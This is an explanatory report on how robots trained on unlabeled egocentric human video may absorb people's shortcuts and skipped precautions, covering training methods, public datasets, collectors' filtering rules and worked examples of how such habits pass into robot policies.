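# What norms and shortcuts robots absorb when imitating unlabeled human video

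## How do robots learn from unlabeled human video?

Robot learning from human video means training robots on recordings of people doing physical work, such as folding laundry, washing dishes or assembling parts. It grew out of a shortage of data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, and Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, credits much of AI's recent progress to training data on that scale. No comparable body of data exists for robots. The usual substitute is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while the robot logs its own commands. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, point out that every hour of teleoperation ties up a robot, a trained operator and a staged scene. Filming a person costs far less. Most of the new footage is egocentric video, filmed from the person's own viewpoint, usually with a head-mounted camera.

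Companies are already trying out NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a model trained partly on such footage, according to *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog (Docca, 2026). Nexuni is testing it for handling laundry, and Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing.

The footage shows what people did, but rarely whether they did it well or should have done it that way. People take shortcuts, skipping or weakening a precaution to save time or effort. There is no obvious reason why a robot trained to reproduce human behavior would omit these shortcuts.

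### Copying, with and without a record of the actions

A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next actions. The simplest way to train one is behavior cloning. Someone records a demonstrator (the person whose behavior the robot learns from), and the policy learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Write oₜ for the observation at moment t, aₜ for the action, ℓ for the instruction, and π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) for the probability that the policy gives to that action. Behavior cloning adjusts the policy to make this sum as large as possible:

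Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

The sum covers every moment of every recording. It grows when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions, and it has no term for whether those actions were good choices.

Many current policies use a related objective, flow matching, which also trains the network to reproduce the demonstrated action. The trainer blends that action with random noise, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the action. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and follows the learned directions to produce an action.

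A common design for such policies is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and train it to output robot actions based on camera images and an instruction.

Behavior cloning needs a record of the action taken at each time step, aₜ. A teleoperated robot logs these actions, but a video of a person contains only observations. Researchers call learning from such recordings imitation from observation, and every method for it has to either estimate the missing actions or use a training signal that doesn't require them.

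### Three missing labels

"Unlabeled" human video may lack one or more of three kinds of label. An action label records the demonstrator's movement in a form that a policy can learn to predict. A quality label rates how well the demonstrator did the task, and a permissibility label records whether the behavior was allowed.

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 clips of workers clearing a jammed packaging machine, and in 300 of them the worker reaches in without switching the machine off. An action label for one of these 300 clips would give the path of the worker's hand. A quality label might well be favorable, since the jam is cleared and the line restarts sooner. Only a permissibility label would mark the clip as a problem.

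Most technical work on human video supplies only the action labels. When researchers do filter for quality, they often mean the quality of the recording. In *LAPT-Scale*, for instance, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed corrupted and blurry clips, and segments with a lot of camera motion or little contact between hands and objects. These filters would not remove a sharp, steady clip of someone reaching into a running machine.

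### From pixels to a training signal

One way to supply the missing action is to estimate it from the video. This estimate of the demonstrator's action, called a pseudo-action, takes the place of a recorded one. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Because the camera sits on a moving head, software first estimates where the camera was throughout the clip. A detector then finds the hands, and a second network estimates their three-dimensional pose in each frame. Combining the poses with the camera's path puts the whole motion into one coordinate system.

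Next comes retargeting, the conversion of a human motion into one that a robot could make. Sun and colleagues treat each hand as a two-fingered gripper. The gripper's position is the midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and its opening is the distance between them:

p = ½ (p_thumb + p_index)

g = ‖p_thumb − p_index‖

A robot with fingers can keep more of the detail. *EgoScale* (2026), a study of dexterous robot hands, uses 21 tracked points on the human hand. Its pipeline maps them onto a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

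Pseudo-actions are noisy because fingers disappear behind objects, hands leave the frame, and a tracker can output a plausible path that the hand never took. In *ACE-Ego-0*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy trained on these estimates as if they were a robot's own logs will copy the tracker's mistakes. They therefore give full weight to the hand's position and less to its rotation and grip, and they lower the weight further wherever the track jumps implausibly. These weights correct for tracking errors and don't account for the person's conduct. A hand path also leaves out force, so a worker who presses gently and one who presses hard can produce the same label.

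Latent actions remove the need for a hand tracker. Xiang and colleagues train an encoder that takes two neighboring frames and outputs a short list of numbers (32, for example), called the latent action. A decoder receives the first frame and the latent action and has to reproduce the second frame. Since the decoder already has the first frame, the best use of so few numbers is to describe what changed, which in manipulation footage is largely the movement of hands and objects.

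Comparing pixels alone trains the encoder poorly because the static background dominates the comparison. Xiang and colleagues add penalties for errors in object structure and in optical flow, the pattern of motion across the image. Removing the flow penalty cut the success rate on the hard setting of a simulated benchmark from 89.3% to 77.8%. The trained encoder then labels the video with latent actions, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model learns to predict them from the image and the instruction.

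Xiang and colleagues also compared latent actions with hand paths on a real robot, keeping the robot data fixed and changing only the human video. Average success over three tasks was 55.0% with no human video. With latent actions, it rose to 63.3% at 1,000 hours of video, 80.0% at 3,000 and 85.0% at 5,000. With hand-path labels, it rose at first but was back to 55.0% at 5,000 hours, which Xiang and colleagues suspect was due to tracking noise. They ran 20 trials per task in their main comparison, so a difference of a few percentage points means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap at 5,000 hours.

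World-action models predict future video frames and actions together. When footage has no action labels, the model can be trained on its frame predictions alone. Sun and colleagues pretrained such a model on 15,000 hours of egocentric video without action labels, then trained it on robot demonstrations. Its average success rate on RoboDojo, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, was 9.45%, compared with 3.15% for the same model without the video. When they let the action part of the model use the predicted frames, the rate rose to 14.35%. These are low scores on a hard test, but the gain did not depend on any estimate of how the hands in the video had moved.

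The robot doesn't need to generate video while it works. In the design that *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) uses for most of its experiments, the action part of the model has access to the first frame but not to the predicted ones, so the model can skip generating them and compute its next movements directly. The human footage then affects the robot only through the weights learned in training. Training on frame prediction favors the most likely continuation of a scene, which depends largely on what people usually do next. This suggests that the model absorbs people's habits, though that is an inference rather than a measurement.

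Human video can also be used to train a reward model, which rates how well a recorded or proposed behavior does a task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, pretrained one to estimate how close a scene is to the finished task. When the robot's own attempt fails in a recoverable way, the learned models propose and rank corrective actions, and the corrections become training data for the next version of the policy. Success across seven real-world tasks rose from 40% to 81%. The robots' initial policy was also pretrained on human video, so the reward model supplements imitation.

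### Why robot data comes second

Human video cannot tell a robot how its own arm responds to a command. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, note that visual features learned from human video still need robot data or a suitable action interface before a robot can use them. Developers therefore usually train in stages: pretraining on a large amount of human video, then post-training on a smaller amount of robot data. EgoScale's recipe has a bridge in the middle. As *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* recounts it, pretraining on 20,854 hours of human video comes first. Then come about 50 hours of human recordings with cameras arranged as on the robot, together with about 4 hours of robot data, and finally training on the particular task. (Some teams mix the sources instead. Li and colleagues pretrained on 1,480 hours of human video and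 4,530 hours of robot and simulation data at once.)

Sun and colleagues tested how little robot data is enough for a robot to learn a cloth-folding task. They kept 500 human demonstrations fixed and reduced the number of robot demonstrations. With 100 robot demonstrations, the robot still succeeded 80% of the time under familiar conditions. With 20, the human demonstrations could no longer make up for the lack of robot data. But when the model was first trained more broadly, on many kinds of human activity and about 90 hours of generic robot data, the same 20 robot demonstrations were enough to reach 80% again.

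The second stage of training may weaken what the robot learned in the first. LAPT-Scale trains a single action module, first on latent actions and then on real robot actions. In the second stage, the robot data updates the same weights that were trained on human video, and the training objective doesn't penalize forgetting. The severe form of this loss is called catastrophic forgetting. A few hundred hours of careful teleoperation might overwrite a dangerous habit copied from human video, but hurried teleoperation might overwrite a careful one.

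Some of what the model learns in the first stage survives. When Xiang and colleagues removed that stage and changed nothing else, success fell from 85.0% to 55.0%, and extra robot training to make up for the missing computation did not help (53.3%). These success rates don't show which human habits the model kept. If a habit persists, it is most likely to appear in situations the robot data never covered, because nothing in that data would have corrected it.

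Another of Sun and colleagues' experiments makes this plausible. Their robot put familiar objects into a basket with 60% success, but new ones with only 10%. Adding human demonstrations with new objects raised success on new objects to 60%, so human behavior filled a gap in the robot's own data. However, the human and robot demonstrations shared a training stage, so this result is weaker evidence about what survives a later stage.

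### How much footage there is

Ma and colleagues list the size of the main public collections. A selection follows, with one addition, NVIDIA's Human-1M.

| Dataset | Hours | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated robots, 564 scenes |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Teleoperated robots, a fleet of 100 |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life, 931 camera wearers |
| Human-1M (public part) | 100,000 | Egocentric video with head and hand tracking |
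| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Factory work, 14,228 workers |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web video, egocentric and third-person |

According to its dataset page, *Egocentric-100K* contains about two million clips and is the largest collection of manual labor footage. It is the closest public match to the packaging-machine clips because it shows people doing industrial work.

In NVIDIA's own post about the release, Docca confirms the 100,000 open hours of egocentric human data and links to a browser for Human-1M. The "1M" seems to refer to a larger collection that NVIDIA has not released. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, a blog post citing an NVIDIA announcement, describes the release as a tenth of a million-hour internal corpus. He lists its labels as continuous head and hand tracking and language annotations. Hand tracking provides much of the information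 that the missing action labels would. None of the labels he lists covers how well the work was done or whether the worker was allowed to do it that way.

In November 2026, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a world-action model pretrained mostly on human video. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that the pretraining data includes about 403,000 hours of egocentric human video, 10,000 hours of people demonstrating tasks with handheld grippers, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled comparison, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video increased.

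Other groups report similar gains. *ZimaBlue* (2026), from the research group Joy Future Academy, raised the success rate on real robots from 36.1% to 77.8% by training on more than 120,000 hours of video instead of only the target robot's data. That video shows robots as well as people, so the gain can't be attributed to human footage alone.

### Human video against robot data

HumanScale tested whether pretraining on human video works better than pretraining on the same number of hours of robot data. Ma and colleagues assembled two 5,000-hour pretraining sets. One was egocentric video from HumanNet, with pseudo-actions from retargeted hand poses. The other pooled recordings from several kinds of robot, with exact logged actions. They trained the same world-action model on each set, starting from Wan2.2, an existing video-generation model. Both versions then received the same post-training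 on 15 tasks from AgiBot World, with 100 expert demonstrations per task.

Ma and colleagues mainly measured prediction loss, the error in predicting a robot's recorded actions. They computed it on new recordings of the 15 practiced tasks, with unfamiliar objects, and on 25 tasks left out of post-training. On the practiced tasks, loss was similar after human video (0.0067) and after robot data (0.0071). On the new tasks, it was about 20% lower after human video (0.0204 against 0.0254). Loss on the new tasks kept falling as human video increased, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, but stayed near 0.025 as robot data increased.

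Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Human video covers more places, objects and kinds of activity, and people also work faster than teleoperated robots. The 100 hours of human video contained roughly 45,000 trajectories, and the 100 hours of robot data about 8,000. Comparing equal hours is fair for someone deciding how to spend a recording budget, but it doesn't isolate anything special about human behavior, because the human set has more than five times as many examples.

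Pretraining on human video raised a real robot's success rate from 40.0% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90.0% with new ones, compared with no pretraining on either human video or robot data. The abstract reports these gains of 52.5 and 90 percentage points as percentages, in a sentence that seems to compare human video with robot data. Its 24% reduction in loss is also relative to the version without pretraining. The evidence favoring human video over robot data is therefore limited to prediction loss for one type of model, and Ma and colleagues left VLAs to later work.

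The real-robot trials consisted of placing a cup on a coaster, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping. A robot could pass all three without reaching a point where a person might be tempted to skip a precaution.

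## How often do people cut corners in the footage?

None of the labels in *Egocentric-100K* marks a shortcut, so nobody can use them to count shortcuts. The available evidence is indirect. Collectors' public rules show what kind of behavior they pay for, and observational studies show how often people skip precautions in everyday work. Based on both, ordinary footage probably contains many shortcuts, but neither source gives a rate for any training set.

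### Who records the footage

Some of the footage comes from people at their normal jobs. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) features Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India, for $90 a month. She had worn a GoPro camera three times, and she learned from the reporter that the recordings were for training robots. Some Indian workers earn an hourly rate for such footage, but according to NPR many others seem to record simply because someone at work tells them to.

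Other collectors recruit workers directly. 7thunit's *Data collection program* offers $15 per usable hour to warehouse and factory workers, who mount a phone, work as usual and upload the video after their shift. Claru's *Workplace Egocentric Video Data for General-Purpose Robotics* describes paying businesses to let their staff record, and reports more than 9,800 accepted hours from 42 countries.

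Home recorders are paid to film their own chores. Devadasan (2026) reports in *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* that Objectways, an Indian data company, pays a woman in Chennai about 250 rupees ($3) an hour. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), citing the outlet Rest of World, reports that a recorder in China earned 20 yuan an hour for six hours of chores a day. In *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, a San Francisco reporter found that the platform Luel offered $6.60 per hour of video and Waffle Video offered $25.

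Other footage is staged. Objectways has fitted out one floor of a building as a three-bedroom house, where NPR watched a woman film herself chopping onions in a fake kitchen. Elsewhere in the company's offices, young men used handheld robot claws to screw bottle lids on and off about 100 times.

These operations are growing quickly. Figure reports in *Introducing Index* that more than 44,000 people contribute each week and that contributors have received $15 million so far. The startup Memories.ai says its network recorded over a million hours in the first month of its platform's trial (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

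Someone paid by the hour for video of washing dishes has no financial reason to rush, because a longer video earns more. But a factory worker filmed on the job may already be under pressure to rush from quotas and a supervisor.

### What gets a clip accepted

Visible hands matter most. Workstream's *Participant Guide*, written for people filming at home, requires arms to be in view for more than 90% of a recording. Luel asks for hands to be visible 95% of the time. It rejected the San Francisco reporter's dishwashing clip, which showed hands in 83% of the sampled frames, then reversed the decision and paid 55 cents.

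A rule like this can change how people work. The reporter describes hunching over as he sliced a cucumber so the phone on his forehead would capture all ten fingers. Cooks are often taught to curl their fingertips behind their knuckles, which keeps them away from the blade but can hide them from a camera overhead. Requiring people to show their fingers might discourage this safer grip, though the reporter doesn't say it did.

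Of the collectors covered here, Workstream has the clearest safety rules. It bars power tools, heavy machinery, heights, fire, hazardous materials, and any action that could endanger the participant or others. Most of these rules exclude whole activities, and only the last would cover a permitted chore done dangerously, such as careless knife work. The guide's separate table of unusable footage doesn't list unsafe conduct. It is unclear how strictly reviewers apply the prohibitions, since the guide bans filming in bathrooms but gives cleaning the toilet as an example of a valuable activity.

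Claru mentions safety among the conditions workers adapt to, along with clutter and lack of space. Its first quality criterion is that work should happen "at real speed under real time pressure". This suits a buyer who wants a robot to cope with a real kitchen during service. Time pressure is also a common reason people skip precautions, so selecting footage for it probably selects for shortcuts too.

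Figure screens uploads for technical, visual and semantic quality, then checks how well each one matches its assigned task. Its human analysts look for contributors trying to fool the filters. The company doesn't mention safe practice in its description of this process.

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of footage of skilled work. The team used software to check that the camera was on the contributor's head, that hands were visible and that the contributor was doing the named task. They also removed footage of children, other people's faces and private text. None of their nine processing stages checks whether the work was safe or correct.

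| Collector | Who records | Pay | What reviewers or filters look for | Safe practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstream | People at home | Per usable hour | Visible arms, good light, continuous hand use | Bars hazardous activities and dangerous acts |
| 7thunit | Factory and warehouse workers | $15 per usable hour | Normal work, with hands and objects in view | Not mentioned |
| Claru | Staff of partner businesses | Side income | Natural pace, real tools, connected steps | A site condition to work around |
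| Figure | People at home and at work | $15 million in total | Image quality, match to task, variety | Not mentioned |
| Amirian and colleagues | Skilled workers, on their own premises | Paid, rate not given | Visible hands, time on task, privacy | No check among the nine stages |

Private contracts may contain safety terms that these public descriptions omit. EconoTimes, citing the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that some buyers specify the lighting, the backgrounds and particular movements. Shao writes that Memories.ai's customers increasingly want more kinds of workplace, task and camera angle. A request for safe conduct would be harder to check than a request for good lighting, because the checker would have to know what safe conduct looks like in each trade.

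### Filters that remove precautions

Some filters could make the people in the footage look more careless than they are. Amirian and colleagues keep only the segments in which the contributor's hands perform the named task, and they cut every long stretch without visible hands. Workstream rejects footage of people standing idle, waiting or pausing for long. Many precautions look like the footage these filters remove, as when a worker walks to a power switch, waits for a blade to stop turning, or lets a pan cool before picking it up.

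In the packaging-machine example, 700 of the 1,000 workers switch the machine off before reaching in. If the switch is on a wall a few steps away, a filter that keeps only footage of active hands could cut the walk and the wait, leaving only the part where the worker pulls out the jammed carton. Those clips would look much like the 300 in which the worker never switched the machine off. The training data would contain close to 1,000 examples of reaching in and few of switching the machine off.

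Removing duplicates could also distort how often shortcuts appear in the footage. Figure discards video segments that are too similar to ones it has already accepted. If careful workers all follow the same procedure, their clips will resemble each other and Figure will discard more of them, while keeping clips of improvised methods because they are unusual. Where everyone takes the same shortcut, the filter could instead remove more clips of the shortcut. Both effects are inferences from how the filters work, and testing them would require comparing the footage before and after filtering.

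### What the labels in Egocentric-100K contain

*Egocentric-100K* lists each clip's factory, worker, clip number, duration, width, height, frame rate, file size and video format. It has no fields for task, safety or quality. Someone looking for workers clearing jams would have to watch the footage or have a model search it. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 50 years to watch all 100,405 hours.

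Watching the clips wouldn't always show whether a worker skipped a precaution, either. The clips have no sound, so a viewer can't hear whether a machine is running. At 456 by 256 pixels, a small indicator light or a padlock on a switch may be hard to see. Half of the clips last three minutes or less, and a worker could have shut off the power before the clip began.

The factory and worker labels would still let an auditor find out whether a habit belongs to one person or to a whole site. If nearly everyone in a factory reaches into the running machine, that is the local descriptive norm, meaning what people there usually do. It may conflict with the injunctive norm, which is what they are expected to do. A policy trained on the footage gets direct evidence only of the descriptive norm.

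A first audit need not be enormous. Suppose safety specialists reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen clips of jam-clearing and found that 30% showed a shortcut. If the clips were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

Clips from the same worker or factory are not independent, so the real margin of error would be wider. Finding 1,000 relevant clips would be the harder part, because most factory footage probably shows no jam.

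HubEgo-100K has much richer labels. Its first release contains 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 contributors, and nearly every clip has a task type, a short description and a difficulty rating. Amirian and colleagues used a model to write the descriptions and ratings, and human reviewers have not audited them. The difficulty rating describes the work, not how well the person did it. For example, the model rated 85.4% of the metalwork and welding hours as hard, but no label records whether the welder wore a mask.

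Even a complete count of the shortcuts in HubEgo-100K would not show how common shortcuts are in workplaces generally. Amirian and colleagues rebalanced the collection so that no task dominates, and they warn that the resulting mix doesn't match how often people do each task.

### What observers see people do

Studies in kitchens and hospitals give a rough idea of how often people skip precautions. In 2018, the US Department of Agriculture published results from 383 people who cooked turkey burgers and a salad in test kitchens in North Carolina. Participants failed to wash their hands properly 97% of the times they should have. Most didn't scrub for the recommended 20 seconds, so the figure includes brief rinses as well as no washing at all. Only 34% of those who hadn't seen a training video beforehand checked the burgers with a food thermometer.

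These rates come from cooks who knew researchers were observing them. So a camera alone may not make people careful, at least about steps they don't think are important.

Being watched can still change behavior a great deal. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used the hallway hand-hygiene dispensers about three times as often when a hygiene auditor was in sight. The staff knew what the auditor was checking, but a person filming for a robotics company knows only that the buyer wants to see hands, and Kirubakaran didn't know even that.

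Being filmed could therefore lead people to cut more corners or fewer. A factory worker may follow the rules more closely if a manager might see the video. A home recorder may do the visible part of a chore with unusual care (the San Francisco reporter's apartment had never been so clean) and ignore a precaution that nobody is checking. Someone who wears the camera every day may forget about it.

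Handwashing rates are also a poor guide to how often people cut corners around machines. Dirty hands rarely cause immediate harm, but a running machine can injure someone in a second, so people may well be more careful around it.

### Datasets that label mistakes

A few video collections do mark errors or unsafe acts. The closest to the packaging machine is a set of 691 short security-camera clips from one factory in Eskişehir, Turkey, summarized in Voxel51's *Dataset Card for safe_unsafe_behaviours*. Its four pairs of labels cover whether workers stay inside the marked walkway, have the proper gear and authorization when they work on equipment, close the panel cover afterwards, and avoid excessive forklift loads.

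Factory managers and a safety specialist helped select these clips from 39 days of footage because each showed one of the eight behaviors. The proportion of unsafe clips therefore depends on what the experts selected and doesn't measure how often the workers broke rules.

The labels also show that judging whether an action is allowed can require local knowledge. At this factory, a forklift carrying two blocks counts as safe and one carrying three counts as overloaded. A viewer who didn't know the limit couldn't tell which clip showed the violation. Video also usually doesn't show whether a worker lacks authorization, though it may show missing gear.

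Two better-known collections label mistakes in following a procedure. CaptainCook4D contains 384 recordings of people cooking from recipes, including many in which participants made errors on request. Assembly101 shows 53 people taking apart and reassembling toy vehicles, with labels for mistakes and corrections. The frequency of errors in CaptainCook4D therefore partly reflects its design, and a mistake in Assembly101, such as a misplaced toy wheel, is not a safety violation. These collections are more useful for building and testing error detectors than for estimating how often people cut corners.

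### Four kinds of bad habit

The behaviors a robot might wrongly copy fall into four overlapping kinds, which differ in what a reviewer needs to know to spot them.

Skipped precautions are protective steps that the demonstrator leaves out, whether or not a rule requires them. A cook who shapes raw turkey into burgers and then makes a salad without washing her hands has skipped one. To spot a skipped precaution, a reviewer has to notice that a step is missing and know that it didn't happen off camera.

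Some shortcuts break an explicit rule, such as putting a third block on the forklift in Eskişehir. A reviewer needs the rulebook as well as the video to identify these, because another factory might allow the same load. Reaching into the running packaging machine skips a precaution in any factory, and it also breaks an explicit rule if the factory requires workers to switch the machine off first.

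Careless handling means treating objects more roughly than they can safely bear. An Objectways employee gave NPR the example of the stainless steel plates used in many Indian households. A robot that learned to handle steel plates could grip hard or drop one without damage, but the same treatment would smash a ceramic plate in an American kitchen. The demonstrator might not have been careless, since the handling was good enough for steel plates. Video is also a poor guide to how hard someone is gripping.

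Other acts are safe only for a skilled person. One of Claru's sample clips shows a worker guiding fabric through an industrial overlock machine, which stitches the edge of the cloth while a blade trims it. An experienced operator can feel the cloth start to pull and knows how close her fingers can go. A safety specialist could correctly find nothing wrong with the clip, but a robot that copied the path of the worker's hands without her sense of touch could jam the machine or ruin the cloth.

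## How does a human habit pass into a robot's behavior?

A policy trained by behavior cloning learns how often people do each thing in each situation. If the people in the footage sometimes skip a precaution, an accurate policy will predict that they sometimes skip it, and a robot that acts on those predictions will sometimes skip it too. Experiments support parts of this account, but the full path from an unsafe habit on video to an unsafe robot is still an inference.

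### Learning how often people skip a step

In the packaging-machine example, 300 of the 1,000 workers reach in without switching the machine off. Suppose all the jams look alike to the policy, and let q be the probability it gives to reaching straight in. At the moment when a worker either heads for the switch or doesn't, the behavior-cloning objective comes down to this:

300 log q + 700 log(1 − q)

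The sum is largest, and the policy fits the footage best, where 300/q = 700/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. A policy that never skipped the switch would have q = 0, and the sum would be minus infinity because 300 of the recordings would have probability zero.

What the robot does next depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. One way is sampling, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes as drawing values at random so that more probable ones come up more often. Flow-matching policies usually work like this, since they start from fresh random noise each time. A robot that sampled would reach into the running machine in 30% of jams. With 20 jams a day, that means six skips on an average day. If each jam is independent, the probability of a day without any is

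0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or about one day in 1,250.

A real network would match the 30% only roughly. Some older policies output something close to the average of the demonstrated actions instead of matching their frequencies. That fails when people do a task in different ways, because the average of a path to the switch and a path into the machine leads to neither. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching partly because it can represent several valid ways of doing the same task, but that ability also lets it represent a minority's bad habit.

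### Always taking the commonest act

A developer could instead make the robot always take the most probable action. With 700 clips of careful behavior and 300 of careless behavior, the robot would switch the machine off every time.

But the policy makes a separate prediction for each situation it can tell apart. Suppose 700 of the clips come from quiet shifts and 300 from busy ones, and the policy can see the difference from the cartons piling up on the belt. Most of the skips happen when people are busy:

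| Shift | Clips | Skips | Robot that samples | Robot that takes the commonest act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 700 | 80 | Skips in 11% of jams | Never skips |
| Busy | 300 | 220 | Skips in 73% of jams | Always skips |

If the robots' jams are split between quiet and busy shifts as in the footage, both robots skip the switch 30% of the time overall. The robot that takes the most common action skips it only on busy shifts, and does so more often than the workers it learned from did on those shifts. Anyone who watched it only on quiet shifts would see no skips and think it was safe.

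Taking the commonest act therefore removes a habit only in situations where most people avoid it.

### What the demonstrator knew

Some of the 300 workers may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps a colleague had already cut the power at a panel out of view.

Take the extreme case, in which the power was already off in all 300 clips and the other 700 workers switched it off themselves. Nobody took a shortcut. But if nothing in the image shows whether the power is on, the policy still learns to reach straight in 30% of the time. Write u for something the demonstrator knows but the policy can't observe, and π_D for the demonstrator's behavior. The policy learns an average over the possible values of u:

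π(a | o) = Σᵤ P(u | o) π_D(a | o, u)

If the power is on in 70% of the jams the robot faces, as it was in the footage, a robot that samples its actions will reach into a live machine in 21% of them (0.3 × 0.7), though none of its demonstrators did.

Many everyday checks are just as hard to see. A cook might tap the handle of a pan to feel whether it is hot, and the video shows the tap but not the temperature. A worker might glance sideways to make sure nobody is standing near a blade, but a head-mounted camera misses the glance if she moves only her eyes.

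Filtering may remove even a recorded glance. Wang and colleagues keep only the frames in which the wearer is working with her hands or has finished, and drop those in which she is walking or turning her head. The software doesn't count a frame as manipulation if her head is turning at 10 degrees a second or faster, so it would delete a look over the shoulder.

Instructions to the people filming can remove checks even earlier. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection of egocentric video, most of it from industry partners. Demonstrators for the industry footage were told to act decisively and avoid "unnecessary hesitation or corrective motions". A pause to check for danger could easily look like unnecessary hesitation.

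### A different body

A shortcut can also depend on abilities the robot lacks. Someone who reaches past a moving part may be relying on her ability to snatch her hand back, but if nothing goes wrong during filming, the footage won't show her doing it.

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successful demonstrations teach a robot to recover from failure. It used four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a brush into a cup. After training on 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded 37.5% of the time from a normal start and never when it started after something had gone wrong. Adding 300 successful human demonstrations raised the success rate from a normal start to 45.0%, but the robot still never recovered from a failure. A robot could plausibly copy a risky reach in the same way, without learning what to do when the reach goes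 wrong.

People and robots also differ in their use of touch. Wang and colleagues' system assumes that an object stays fixed relative to the gripper once grasped. A person carrying a full pan by its handle can feel it start to tip and tighten her grip, but this robot would carry on as if the pan had not shifted.

Sometimes the difference in bodies interferes with learning instead. Punamiya and colleagues found that human video made one of their three robots worse at bagging groceries, while the other two improved. The people in the video opened the bag with both hands before putting anything in, but operators had made the robot that got worse prop the bag open with one gripper and load it with the other. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that the two strategies conflicted. A human habit may therefore disrupt a robot's own way of doing a task without replacing it.

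### Spurious cues and causal confusion

A robot can skip a precaution without having copied anyone's shortcut. Suppose the footage comes from two factories, a careful one with a green floor and a careless one with a gray floor. Floor color predicts quite well whether a worker will switch off the machine, so the policy may come to rely on it. In a third factory with strict rules and a gray floor, the robot would then leave the machine running. The floor color is a spurious cue, which predicts the action in the training data but has no bearing on it.

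Busy shifts, by contrast, do cause workers to skip the switch, so a policy that skips it on those shifts has predicted its demonstrators correctly.

In a related problem, causal confusion, a policy mistakes a consequence of an action for a reason to take it. Suppose a red lamp lights up while a worker holds down the stop button. The lamp is already lit in nearly every frame that shows a hand pressing the button, so the policy can predict pressing from the lamp alone. When a jam occurs, the lamp is dark, so the robot never presses the button. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and found that giving a policy more information could make it perform worse. Hiding the lamp from the camera might fix the problem in this example.

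The remedy depends on which fault a robot has. Footage from more factories, with floors of many colors, would make the floor a less useful cue. De Haan and colleagues proposed finding out which features matter by letting the policy act or by asking an expert. Neither approach would remove a shortcut that people actually take. If people in most factories skip the switch when they are busy, more footage will only strengthen the policy's prediction that busy people skip it.

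### Conventions, routes and the order of steps

The closest thing to a direct test is an egg-sorting experiment in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). The robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons in no particular arrangement. The researchers then filmed about five hours of people sorting eggs into two cartons by color. A robot trained only on the robot data put 57% of the eggs in the correct carton, close to guessing. After training on an equal mix of robot data and human video, it sorted 78% correctly.

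Only the human video showed the sorting rule, so the robot must have learned it from there. The rule is harmless, and the people filming followed it on purpose, but a policy learns harmless conventions the same way it learns any others. If the robot data doesn't show which carton an egg goes in, or whether to use a switch first, the policy can learn it from what people do in the video.

The robot also needed varied earlier training on robot data to benefit from human video. The video gave no benefit without that training, or when the training covered only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. This suggests that robots could become more prone to absorbing human habits as their general training improves.

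Routes seem to transfer especially well. In *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a system called EgoHumanoid to train a 1.3-meter humanoid to walk and handle objects. For each of four tasks, they recorded 100 robot demonstrations in a laboratory and 300 human demonstrations in places such as homes and shops. They tested the robot in the kinds of scenes that only the human video covered, with 20 trials per setting.

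The average score, which counts the share of steps completed, rose from 31% with robot data alone to 82% with both. They also trained a version on human video alone. The table shows how often the robot got through the first two steps of two tasks:

| Training data | Carry pillow to bed | Place pillow | Push cart to display | Grasp toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Human only | 100% | 95% | 100% | 5% |
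| Both | 100% | 95% | 100% | 60% |

The robot learned where to walk and how to approach the bed from human video alone, but it needed both kinds of data to grasp precisely.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in a much larger dataset. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where a real robot's wrist would go fell by about a fifth, but predictions of the wrist's rotation and the fingertips' positions did not consistently improve. The researchers suspect that errors in tracking the hands hide these finer movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments anyway.

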